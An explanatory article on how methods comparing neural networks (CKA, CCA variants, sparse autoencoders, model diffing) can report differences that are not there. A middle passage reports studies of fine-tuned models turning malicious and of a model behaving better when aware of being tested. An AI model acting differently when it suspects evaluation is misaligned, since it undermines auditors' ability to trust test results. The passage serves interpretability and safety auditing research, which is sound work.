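# Spurious differences produced by methods that compare two neural networks

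## How a comparison can report a difference that is not there

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers that a layer outputs for a given input are its *activations*. Researchers compare the activations of two networks to learn, for example, what a round of training changed inside a model, or whether two models from different companies reach their answers in the same way. Comparing the internals of two models to find what differs is called *model diffing*. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken it to version control, which shows programmers what changed between two versions of a program so they don't have to reread all of it. Every such comparison relies on assumptions about what counts as the same. When those assumptions are wrong, the method can report a *spurious difference*,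 one that does not exist between the two networks.

### One function, many sets of activations

In most comparisons, a researcher first feeds the same inputs to both networks and records the outputs of one layer in a table for each network, with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, calls this table the *representation*.

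Network A has a layer of three neurons. The next layer multiplies their activations by the weights 1, 2 and 3 and adds up the results. Network B is a copy of A with the third neuron moved to the front, together with its incoming weights, and the next layer's weights reordered to 3, 1, 2 to match.

| Input | Activations in A | Activations in B | Output of A and of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 0, 5 | 5, 2, 0 | 17 |
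| Second | 0, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 3 | 9 |
| Third | 4, 1, 0 | 0, 4, 1 | 6 |

The outputs agree on every input because the same products are added, only in a different order. Yet a comparison that matches neurons by position finds a change in all nine entries, averaging 2.7 in a layer whose average activation is 1.8. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) recounts that Hecht-Nielsen pointed out in 1990 that a layer's neurons can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing the network's output. A layer of M neurons has M! equivalent orderings, which is six for three neurons and more than three million for ten. Nothing makes two networks that start training from different random weights end up with the same ordering.

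An easy fix is to compare inputs with inputs. Multiplying the first row of A's table by the second, entry by entry, and adding the products gives 5. The same calculation gives 8 for the first and third rows, and 3 for the second and third. Network B gives the same three numbers because the order of the columns doesn't affect the sum.

Reordering is the simplest way to change activations without changing the function, but rescaling also works. Suppose the neurons are of the common ReLU type, which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero. If we double the incoming weights of A's third neuron and halve its outgoing weight, from 3 to 1.5, the outputs are still 17, 9 and 6. However, the product of the first two rows rises from 5 to 20, while that of the first and third stays at 8, so the first input now most resembles the second instead of the third.

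Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed that in a two-layer network without a nonlinearity, any invertible matrix can transform the hidden layer without changing the output, as long as its inverse goes into the next layer's weights. They used this freedom to arrange one network's hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They added a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero, copied it, and scaled up the copies until they dominated the table of row products, all without changing the output. With such steps, two networks that compute exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated tables, and two that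 compute different functions can have highly correlated ones. For ReLU-type networks, the range of similarity scores possible for a single function grows with the width of the layer, up to a limit that is the same for every function.

These results concern which networks can exist, but training may not find the extreme cases. Both papers show that a preference for small weights can remove much of the freedom, and Braun and colleagues found that networks robust to noise in their weights had to use representations tied to the task. Even so, Klabunde and colleagues explain that different representations do not imply different outputs, although two networks that give different outputs must have different representations at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the gap.

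### A single number or a list

Comparison methods fall into two families. A *similarity score* measures how alike two representations are with a single number. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which builds on the input-by-input comparison above. Every score is designed to ignore certain changes, such as reordering or rotation. If it ignores too few, it produces spurious differences, while ignoring too many hides real ones. Either way, the score doesn't show where in the network a difference lies.

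*Sparse dictionaries* give a list of differences instead. They address the problem that single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and stores each one as a direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions by rewriting a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a *latent*. Its direction stays fixed after training, while its activation strength varies with the input and is usually zero.

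Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the usual training cost:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

x stands for the layer's activations, x̂ for the SAE's reconstruction of them, and z for the strengths of the latents. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the *L1 penalty*, is the sum of the strengths of all active latents multiplied by λ, and it pushes the SAE to use few latents and keep them weak. Gao and colleagues preferred to drop the penalty, keep the k strongest latents for each input and set the rest to zero.

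Suppose the layer has two neurons and the dictionary has four latents, twice the layer's width, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Activations of (3, 4) can be reconstructed exactly by latent 3 at strength 5, or by latent 1 at strength 3 plus latent 2 at strength 4. The L1 penalty is 5 for the first option and 7 for the second, so training favors latent 3. If latent 4 is never needed to reconstruct an input, it never fires. Gao and colleagues call a latent *dead* when it has not fired in 10 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In their tests, up to 90% of the latents died without countermeasures.

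Now suppose that on some prompt a base model produces the activation (2, 0), and the fine-tuned model, which is the same model after further training, produces (5, 4). The SAE represents the base model's activation as latent 1 at strength 2, and the fine-tuned model's as latent 1 at strength 2 plus latent 3 at strength 5. The comparison therefore lists latent 3 as the only difference. A researcher who has seen latent 3 fire on French text would suspect that fine-tuning had something to do with French.

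Comparing sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries can also show a difference between identical models. Suppose a separate SAE is trained on each of two identical models, and latent 3 dies in one of the SAEs, meaning it never activates. To reconstruct the activation (3, 4), the other SAE uses latent 3, while the one with the dead latent uses latents 1 and 2. If we match the dictionaries entry by entry, latent 3 will seem to exist in only one model, though both models produce exactly the same outputs.

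One way to avoid the matching problem is to use a single dictionary for both models. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) audits diffusion models after an edit meant to remove a concept. It trains its SAE only on the original model, so that the edit cannot shape the dictionary. However, a concept new to the second model may then have no latent. A crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once, is meant to cover both.

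### Misses, false alarms and null comparisons

A method can find a true difference, miss one, or report one that does not exist. Reducing one of these two errors tends to increase the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken built a dictionary that recovered more of the true differences in artificial data but generally reported more false ones too, and they argue that a safety auditor should accept that tradeoff. They could count both errors because they had made the data themselves, but nobody has a list of the true differences to check against for a real language model.

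Researchers can identify some spurious differences with a *null comparison*, in which they run the whole method on a case where there is nothing to find and see what it reports. In the best-known example, from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted emotional scenes. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, with random weights. Activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still correlated with whether the review was favorable, and a simple classifier trained on them scored above chance. The paper notes that other researchers have also found seemingly meaningful SAE latents in random networks.

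The natural null for comparing two networks is a pair with no difference between them, either a model and itself or a model and its reordered copy. Any difference reported for such a pair comes from the method. Another kind of null uses a relation that is known to be false. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) fitted a linear map between the activations of two models and then rotated the map at random, which destroys the correspondence. CKA did not change, because the score is calculated without the map. A test that accepted a map when either its CKA or its reconstruction accuracy was high enough accepted 12 of 20 false correspondences in Pythia, a family of small language models. A second test changed one model's activations, used the map to apply the corresponding change to the other model, and checked whether the other model's outputs changed in the same way. This test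 rejected every false map and kept the four genuine ones.

### Activations, concepts and behavior

"Fine-tuning gave the model a deception feature" contains three claims: that the activations differ, that the concepts the model represents differ, and that the model behaves differently as a result. The first claim can be true when the other two are false. Networks A and B, for example, have different activations at every neuron but represent the same concepts and behave the same way. Whether a reported difference is spurious therefore depends on which claim the researcher is making.

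*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studied why GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on bad advice in a narrow field such as car maintenance, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The team separated finding latents that had changed from testing whether they affected behavior and interpreting them. They ran one SAE on the model before and after fine-tuning, ranked its 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation had risen, and took the top 1,000 as candidates. This was evidence only about activations, so they tested for an effect on behavior by *steering* the model, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the model's activations. Ten latents stood out because adding them made the original model malicious and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less so. The team then interpreted the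 latents by reading the texts that activated them most, and named the one with the strongest effect a "toxic persona".

Each step can fail on its own. A label is a guess about what a latent means. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* labeled latents by the next word they were most associated with, and its labeling test rejected all 16 fake latents. But when real, strongly associated latents were removed from the model, only 45% had the specific effect on predictions that the label implied, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, warns that an inactive latent does not prove that the information is missing, because another latent may carry it. It also warns that successful steering shows what the model does under steering, which may involve a route that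 the model never uses by itself.

These distinctions matter most to people who audit models before release. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes such an audit. The company trained an SAE on one snapshot of the model, checked that it reconstructed other snapshots about as well, and compared an early snapshot with the final one. On tests of misbehavior, several of the ten latents that rose most were for fake or fictional content. This was one of two findings that led the team to focus the investigation on the model's awareness of being tested. The team then steered the model on 100 test scenarios in which it had never misbehaved. Suppressing some directions linked to that awareness produced misbehavior in up to 8 or 9% of cases, while suppressing ten random latents produced none. If the rise in those latents had been an artifact, the audit would have spent its limited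 time before release on the wrong question. Missing a real difference could have done more harm. Anthropic reported that no latents related to deception or secrecy had surfaced, but conceded that this did not rule out deception.

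## Early similarity scores and the case for CKA, 2017–2019

Similarity scores are the older of the two families of methods. To avoid matching neurons by position, researchers borrowed canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which the statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1936.

### CCA and its two repairs

CCA starts from two tables of activations with the same inputs in the rows, and proceeds in four steps:

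1. Subtract each column's average from the column, which is known as centering.
2. Form one weighted sum of the neurons in each table, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. This correlation is ρ₁.
3. Find further pairs of sums in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller layer has no directions left.
4. Average the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on.

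The score is 1 if every neuron in each layer is an exact mixture of the neurons in the other. Reordering the neurons, rescaling them or mixing them in any reversible way doesn't change the score. That seems right for neural networks, because the next layer's weights can undo any such change.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, were the first to compare deep networks with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). They found that plain CCA has trouble with noise. Suppose two 200-dimensional layers both contain the same 50 dimensions as a smaller layer, but the other 150 are noise in one and useful in the other. CCA gives the small layer the same correlations with both. SVCCA therefore applies a singular value decomposition before CCA to find the directions along which each layer's activations vary most, and keeps only enough of them to cover 99% of the variance.

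The average in step 4 causes another problem, because it counts a direction that carries almost nothing as much as one that carries nearly everything. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared layers during training with their final state and saw many of the correlations still changing long after the network's performance had settled. Their projection-weighted version, PWCCA, uses a weighted average:

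PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum from the first layer, xⱼ holds the activations of neuron j in that layer, and αᵢ measures how much of the layer hᵢ accounts for. Suppose two layers share one direction perfectly (ρ = 1) and another barely (ρ = 0.1). The plain average is 0.55, but if the shared direction has 95% of the weight, PWCCA is 0.955. In artificial data with a known shared signal, the plain average showed a spurious difference, dropping as noise took up more of the dimensions. PWCCA stayed largely stable, and SVCCA was in between.

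### What researchers concluded from the CCA scores

Most of the early findings came from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Raghu and colleagues reported that layers near the input reach their final form first, and that 25 directions found by SVCCA gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 dimensions of a layer. They also reported that two networks trained from different random weights had similar first and last layers but different middle ones.

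Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks on either the true labels or a fixed random shuffle of them, which a network can only memorize. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels resembled each other more than the memorizing networks did. The memorizing networks were no closer to each other than to the networks trained on true labels. Wider networks were more alike than narrow ones. To control for layer size, the team compared random subsets of 128 filters from each final layer, and noted that any remaining bias should make the wide networks look less alike. They also found that 200 networks trained with various learning rates fell into five clusters.

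Some of these findings were supported by evidence other than the similarity score. Raghu and colleagues measured accuracy directly for the 25 directions, and they tested the order of learning by freezing the lower layers early, which saved computation and improved accuracy on new images. The five clusters almost perfectly matched groups that earlier work had found by deleting filters and observing how performance changed. The claim about middle layers had no such behavioral test, although it agreed with an earlier study that matched individual neurons.

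### Three inputs and two neurons

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that CCA ignores too much. Consider two layers, P and Q, with two neurons each:

| Input | P | Q | P after centering | Q after centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6, 1 | 5, 2 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Second | 0, 2 | 7, 0 | −2, 1 | 3, −1 |
| Third | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | −2, −1 | −4, 0 |

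In P, the second and third inputs are close together and the first is far away, while in Q the first and second are close and the third is far away. But after centering, Q's first neuron is exactly 0.25 times P's first neuron plus 3.5 times P's second, and Q's second neuron is 0.25 times P's first minus 0.5 times P's second. Both correlations and the CCA score are therefore 1. PWCCA also gives 1, since it averages the two correlations. SVCCA gives 1 as well, because the weaker direction in each layer accounts for more than 1% of the variance.

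Almost any other numbers in the example would give the same result. The three entries of a centered column add up to zero, so every such column lies in the same plane, and any two columns that are not multiples of each other span that plane. With three inputs, then, for almost any pair of two-neuron layers, the centered columns of each layer are exact linear combinations of the other's.

Kornblith and colleagues proved a general version. Let X and Y be two tables with n inputs, at least n neurons and full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Each table can be made square and invertible by adding rows. Multiplying the inverse of the first square table by the second then gives an invertible matrix A for which XA = Y. A score that is unchanged by every invertible linear map therefore gives X and Y the same result when each is compared with any third layer. Centering lowers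 the threshold by one neuron, which is why two neurons were enough for three inputs.

Some convolutional networks, a common design for images, have layers with more neurons than there are training examples. CCA can also be misleading for narrower layers. *001 Introduction*, a tutorial for the SVCCA code, warns that with only as many inputs as neurons, CCA will probably find high correlations that do not hold up on more data. This inflation depends on layer width, so one pair of layers can look more alike than another just because their widths differ.

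### How CKA works

Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA instead. For centered tables X and Y, its linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX is the product of one neuron's activations in Y and one neuron's activations in X, summed over the inputs. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For P and Q, the four entries are 6, 7, 6 and −1, and their squares add up to 122. The two terms in the denominator are about 24.1 and 26.2, so CKA is 0.19, whereas CCA gave 1.

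The same 122 can be calculated from the dot products of each layer's centered rows with each other, as in the input-by-input comparison of networks A and B. This gives one table per layer, and multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the products gives 122. The entry for the second and third inputs is 3 in P but −12 in Q. CKA is low because the inputs that are similar to each other in P differ from those that are similar in Q.

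CKA stays the same if we rotate a layer, which includes reordering its neurons, or multiply the whole layer by one number, but not if we stretch some directions more than others. Suppose we multiply P's second neuron by 10 and compensate in the next layer, as we did with network A. CCA between the original and altered layers is correctly 1, but CKA is 0.20, almost as low as it is between P and Q.

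So each score fails where the other succeeds. The choice between them depends on whether the scale of a direction is meaningful, and Kornblith and colleagues argued that it is. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar high-variance directions. Distances between inputs depend mainly on those directions, and they have also proved useful in other tasks, such as transferring the style of one image to another. On this view, training is unlikely to produce the altered copy of P. CKA therefore gives each direction a weight that grows with its variance, which also makes the score sensitive to outliers.

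### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues compared the scores on a case with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, each from different random weights. For every layer in one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted the match as correct if it was at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

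| Score | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without the denominator | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

A variant of CKA that compares inputs by distance scored between 80.6% and 99.3%, depending on its settings. Most of the CCA scores did about as well as guessing. The plain CCA average did far worse, so its highest value systematically fell on a wrong layer. Changing SVCCA's 99% cutoff didn't help.

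SVCCA showed little correspondence between the middle layers of separately trained networks, as it had in 2017, but CKA matched almost all of them correctly. The layers did correspond, contrary to the earlier claim, and much of the reported difference came from SVCCA.

CKA's advantage was much smaller in a second experiment, in which Kornblith and colleagues trained ten Transformer translation models and compared their 12 sublayers at four points within each sublayer. Every score did far better than chance. PWCCA matched between 87.0% and 96.1% of the sublayers correctly and linear CKA between 73.6% and 95.6%, with PWCCA ahead at three of the four points. All layers in these models have the same width, which may be why the CCA scores improved.

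The test also checks only how a score ranks layers. Even a score that ranks them perfectly may give no basis for deciding whether two layers with a value of 0.7 differ in any way that matters.

### What CKA said about width and depth

Kornblith and colleagues also found, using CKA, that wider networks learn more similar representations. As width grew, the score between networks with different starting weights approached 1, and early layers came close to 1 with fewer channels than later layers did. But *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) showed that CKA can be unreliable when a table of activations has more columns (neurons) than rows (inputs), so the agreement between CCA and CKA does not prove that wider networks learn more similar representations.

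The result on depth had better support. The team made a network deeper by repeating its layers. Doubling the depth raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%, but at eight times the original depth accuracy fell to 91.3%. In the deepest network, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that they added little. The team then trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were not refining the representation.

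### Recurrent networks that solve the same task

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) compared the representations and workings of recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry an internal state from one step to the next. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: remembering three bits, producing a sine wave of a given frequency, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. The networks had four architectures, from a simple "vanilla" design to the more complex LSTM, and one of two activation functions, ReLU or tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

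SVCCA sorted the networks by architecture and activation function on all three tasks, and CKA gave similar results. Neither score uses the order in which the states occur. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) explains that CKA treats a changing state as a static trace.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore also looked for each network's fixed points, the states it stays in while the input is constant. In the memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three bits, and unstable ones that steered it between them. The team nudged the network away from each fixed point 100 times, recorded where it ended up, and drew the transitions as a graph. The graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions. In the sine wave task, the layout of the fixed points didn't group networks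 by architecture or activation function either. In the adding task, the layout grouped them by activation function, but not strongly by architecture.

The team also compared trained networks with untrained ones. SVCCA scored trained and untrained ReLU networks as more similar to each other, on average, than to tanh networks. This makes it a poor guide to what networks compute, because trained ReLU and tanh networks can both do the task, unlike untrained ones.

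The sorting therefore looks like a spurious difference, at least as a claim about how the networks solve the task. But a graph of fixed points omits the points' locations and can miss real differences. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, tested this with a task in which a network must base its decision on one signal and ignore another, much like the adding task. They fitted a small circuit to each of the ten best networks of every type. In ReLU networks, the neurons that signal which input matters suppress the neurons carrying the irrelevant input. In tanh networks, they instead push those neurons to the flat top of the tanh curve, where more input has almost no effect.

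The two circuits should behave differently when the irrelevant signal is stronger than any in training. In simulations, such a signal affected the decisions of ReLU networks but not those of tanh networks, as predicted. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) had also found that switching from tanh to ReLU changed the types of solution that networks learned. The sorting by activation function can therefore reflect a real difference in computation, even between networks that perform equally well on the inputs they were trained for.

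The scores may not have measured that difference. Tolmachev and Engel found that the paths of the internal states already differed by activation function in untrained networks with random weights, and that training widened the gap, but the differences in fixed points largely disappeared in random networks. Fixed points can also mislead in the other direction. In *DFORM*, Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2024) directly matched the motion of pairs of trained networks and found that it can be functionally similar even when the fixed points and other resting patterns look clearly different.

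There is less evidence for the sorting by architecture. Tolmachev and Engel trained only vanilla networks, so their results don't show whether an LSTM solves these tasks differently. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found one such difference in the adding task, where vanilla networks stored the running total along a single direction and the more complex designs spread it over many. They still judged the strategy to be essentially the same.

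## The block structure and tests that moved CKA without changing the network, 2020–2023

After CKA had matched layers well, researchers used it to draw broader conclusions about how networks differ. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) asked how the inside of an image classifier changes as it gets wider or deeper. They found that very large networks contain a long run of layers that look almost the same as each other, but unlike the corresponding layers in a second network of the same design. Two years later, they traced the pattern to a small share of the test images.

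### A block of similar layers

The team trained ResNets, a common type of image network in which each small group of layers adds its output to its input. Their networks for CIFAR-10 had up to 164 layers or up to ten times the standard width, and they trained each design from ten random starting points. They calculated CKA between every pair of layers in a network and drew the scores as a heatmap. Large networks make it difficult to hold the activations for the whole test set in memory, so they averaged over batches of 256 images, using a formula whose result doesn't depend on the batch size.

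In small networks the CKA heatmap looked like a checkerboard. In large networks it showed a big square of high scores, mostly in the later layers, which the team called the *block structure*. The block depended on the network's size relative to its training data, so narrower networks also developed one when trained on fewer images.

To find out where the block came from, the team used a version of the CKA formula based on *principal components*. These are the directions along which a layer's activations vary, ordered from the most variance to the least:

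CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² × √Σμⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance of the i-th component in one layer, and uᵢ lists how far each input lies along that component, scaled to length 1. μⱼ and vⱼ are the same quantities for the other layer. If a single component holds nearly all the variance in both layers, the formula reduces to ⟨u₁, v₁⟩², which depends only on those two components. Layers in the block shared such a dominant first component, and removing it before calculating CKA made the block almost disappear.

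High similarity between neighboring layers suggested that many of them do little. The team tested this by training a simple classifier on each layer's activations. In small networks the classifier's accuracy rose steadily with depth, but inside the block it hardly improved. The team also deleted groups of layers one at a time, and found that deletions from the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy in networks with a block but a larger effect in networks without one.

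Small networks trained from different starting points had similar layers at matching depths. In large networks, this was true only outside the block. Inside it, CKA between two networks of the same design was very low, and the team concluded that the block's representations are unique to each model. If so, large networks with nearly the same accuracy represent different things in many of their layers.

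The team also compared the networks' errors without using CKA. They trained 100 deep and 100 wide networks with the same average accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the two groups tended to fail on different images, much more than chance would explain. On ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes, wide and deep networks differed significantly on 419 classes, but the gaps were small. For example, the wide networks scored 74.9% on classes such as buildings and landforms, and the deep ones scored 74.6%.

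### The images behind the block

In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) looked at where each test image lay along the dominant component. A few images had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. The same few stood out in every layer of the block, and they resembled each other. In one 164-layer network they all had blue backgrounds, while in a second network that differed only in its random initialization they had white ones. In networks trained on medical tissue scans, the images that stood out had clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots.

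The decisive test changed only the images used to calculate CKA. When the team dropped the 10% of images that lay furthest along the component, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, dropping 1% was enough. They repeated the test with versions of CKA that compare inputs by angle or by distance. The heatmaps of large networks differed considerably between versions, but removing the dominant images eliminated the block wherever one appeared.

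The strong responses themselves were real. The team filled a whole image with the color of a dominant image's top left pixel. In the first network, solid blue produced even larger activations than the original photograph and solid white produced much smaller ones, while the second network showed the opposite pattern.

This can make two networks look unrelated. Suppose that 10% of the test images dominate one network, a different 10% dominate the other, and each network responds equally strongly to all of its dominant images. Each network's first component then just marks which images are dominant, and ⟨u₁, v₁⟩² is (0.1/0.9)², or about 0.01. CKA would stay close to that value even if the networks represented the remaining 80% of the images identically.

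The 2020 conclusion that block representations are unique to each model should therefore be read more narrowly. The activations do differ, because one network responds strongly to blue backgrounds and another to white ones. But the low score doesn't show that the networks represent the rest of the images differently. Nguyen and colleagues removed dominant images when comparing layers within a network, so the evidence on how similar two networks would be without those images is indirect and comes from changes to training. When they penalized any layer whose first component held more than 20% of the variance, the block disappeared and networks from different starting points became more similar. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.6 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. But the penalty produces different networks, so we can't tell from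 these results exactly how much of the original difference came from the dominant images.

The same problem affects comparisons of one network at different stages of training. In a 110-layer network trained for 300 rounds, the block had its final shape by about round 20, but the images producing it kept changing for much longer. CKA between these early versions and the finished network was low. In a 164-layer network, one image that was dominant at the end of training had a value along the component that dropped sharply at rounds 120 and 240. CKA with the finished network was also very low at those rounds. A researcher could easily mistake such a dip in CKA for a reorganization of everything the network had learned.

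Other findings from 2020 held up. Large networks pass a dominant component through many layers, and the 2022 results explain what it contains. The evidence that some of those layers are redundant still stands because it came from classifiers and from deleting layers, not from CKA. The finding that wide and deep networks make different mistakes also held up.

### What happens to CKA when a group of points moves

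Dominant images are one case of a more general weakness. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when a group of inputs moves together. Take a layer's centered activations and make a copy. In the copy, leave a share r of the inputs where they are and move all the others the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

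[r / (1 − r)] × [‖mean of the unmoved points‖² / average ‖x‖²] × √(effective dimension)

The middle factor is the squared length of the unmoved points' average divided by the average squared length of all the points. The effective dimension is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is again the variance of the i-th component. It equals 25 if 25 components have the same variance and the rest have none, and it is lower if a few components have most of the variance.

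Suppose that 10% of the points don't move, the middle factor is 0.2 and the effective dimension is 25. The limit is then (0.1/0.9) × 0.2 × 5, or about 0.11. The score falls from 1 to about 0.11 even though the unmoved points keep their exact positions and the moved points keep their positions relative to one another.

The score falls because, after a large enough shift, the copy's table of similarities between inputs shows little except which of the two groups each input belongs to. CKA then measures how much this division mattered in the original layer. The product of the first two factors is the share of the original variance that lies between the averages of the two groups. In the example this share is about 2%, so the original has little in common with the copy.

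The theorem also covers a single outlier. Centering removes any shift that all points share, so moving one point away from the rest has the same effect as moving the rest away from it. With 10,000 inputs, r is 1/10,000. If the outlier started at a typical distance from the center, the middle factor is 1, and with an effective dimension of 25 the score approaches about 0.0005 as the outlier moves farther away.

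Moving points in one layer doesn't have to affect the rest of the network. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has weights 1 and 2, and we move some points in the direction (2, −1). The neuron's response to the point (3, 4) is 3 + 8 = 11. Ten steps in that direction take the point to (23, −6), where the response is still 23 − 12 = 11. The response doesn't change because the shift is at right angles to the weights. If this is true for every neuron in the next layer, the network's output stays the same however far the points move.

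Davari and colleagues first confirmed the drop on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes and moved one cube away from the other. Linear CKA and most of the distance-based versions they tried quickly fell below 0.2. One distance-based version didn't change, but its setting makes it sensitive only to very close neighbors, and it is much less informative in other tests.

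They then used a real network, a small CIFAR-10 classifier of the kind on which CKA had done well in 2019. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images, found the boundaries that best separate the ten classes, and moved one class's activations in a direction that didn't cross those boundaries. CKA fell quickly toward zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered activations with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's activations also lowered the score, but only at a much greater distance.

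### Copied neurons and irrelevant noise

Later work found two more ways to lower CKA between layers that carry the same information. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved that equivalent representations need not have high CKA at all. Their example needs only two uncorrelated signals with equal variance. Network A has M neurons that carry the first signal and one that carries the second. Network B has one neuron for the first signal and M for the second. The next layer divides each signal's outgoing weight among its copies, so both networks compute exactly the same function. An invertible linear map also turns either layer into the other. CKA between them is

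2M / (M² + 1)

which is 1 when M is 1, 0.8 when M is 2, about 0.2 when M is 10 and about 0.02 when M is 100. Copying a neuron has the same effect as turning up the volume of its signal. In network A the first signal dominates the table of similarities between inputs, and in network B the second one does. This is the same freedom that Theiss and colleagues had used to manipulate the table of row products, here in a form that gives an exact score.

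Noise can also lower CKA between two networks that share a solution. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to train a recurrent network to solve a task differently from an earlier one, so they penalized similarity between the two. They had to choose the similarity score carefully, because with CKA the new network could avoid the penalty by keeping the old solution in some of its neurons and filling the others with activity unrelated to the task.

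CKA can be close to zero even when the second network contains everything in the first. Suppose the first network's activations for P inputs occupy k dimensions, and the second network contains a rotated copy of them plus many neurons with strong random noise. The noise makes each input similar only to itself, so the second network's table of similarities between inputs has large values on the diagonal and comparatively small ones elsewhere. CKA then falls to √(k/P) or lower. With four dimensions and 10,000 inputs, that is at most 0.02.

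The result of linear regression depends on which network is used to predict the other. Predicting the first network's activations from the second's works perfectly, because the regression can give the noisy neurons zero weight. In the other direction, the share of variance explained falls to k/P, or 0.0004 in the example, since nothing in the first network predicts the noise. Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalized prediction from the new network to the old one. The resulting networks differed in their dynamics as well as their activations. In an adding task like the one Maheswaranathan and colleagues used, standard networks moved along lines of fixed points, while the new ones used oscillations.

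### Heatmaps made to order

In the examples so far, researchers changed the activations by hand or constructed the networks on paper. Davari and colleagues also asked whether training could move CKA while leaving a network's behavior nearly unchanged. They took a trained CIFAR-10 classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to reproduce its original outputs while making its CKA heatmap match a target. Whenever accuracy fell by more than a set amount, the procedure gave more weight to reproducing the outputs.

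| Target for the heatmap | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, distance-based CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| First and last layers alike | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers alike | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers different | 85.4% | 84.3% |

The procedure was flexible enough for the team to produce networks whose CKA heatmaps resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword. These networks had accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%.

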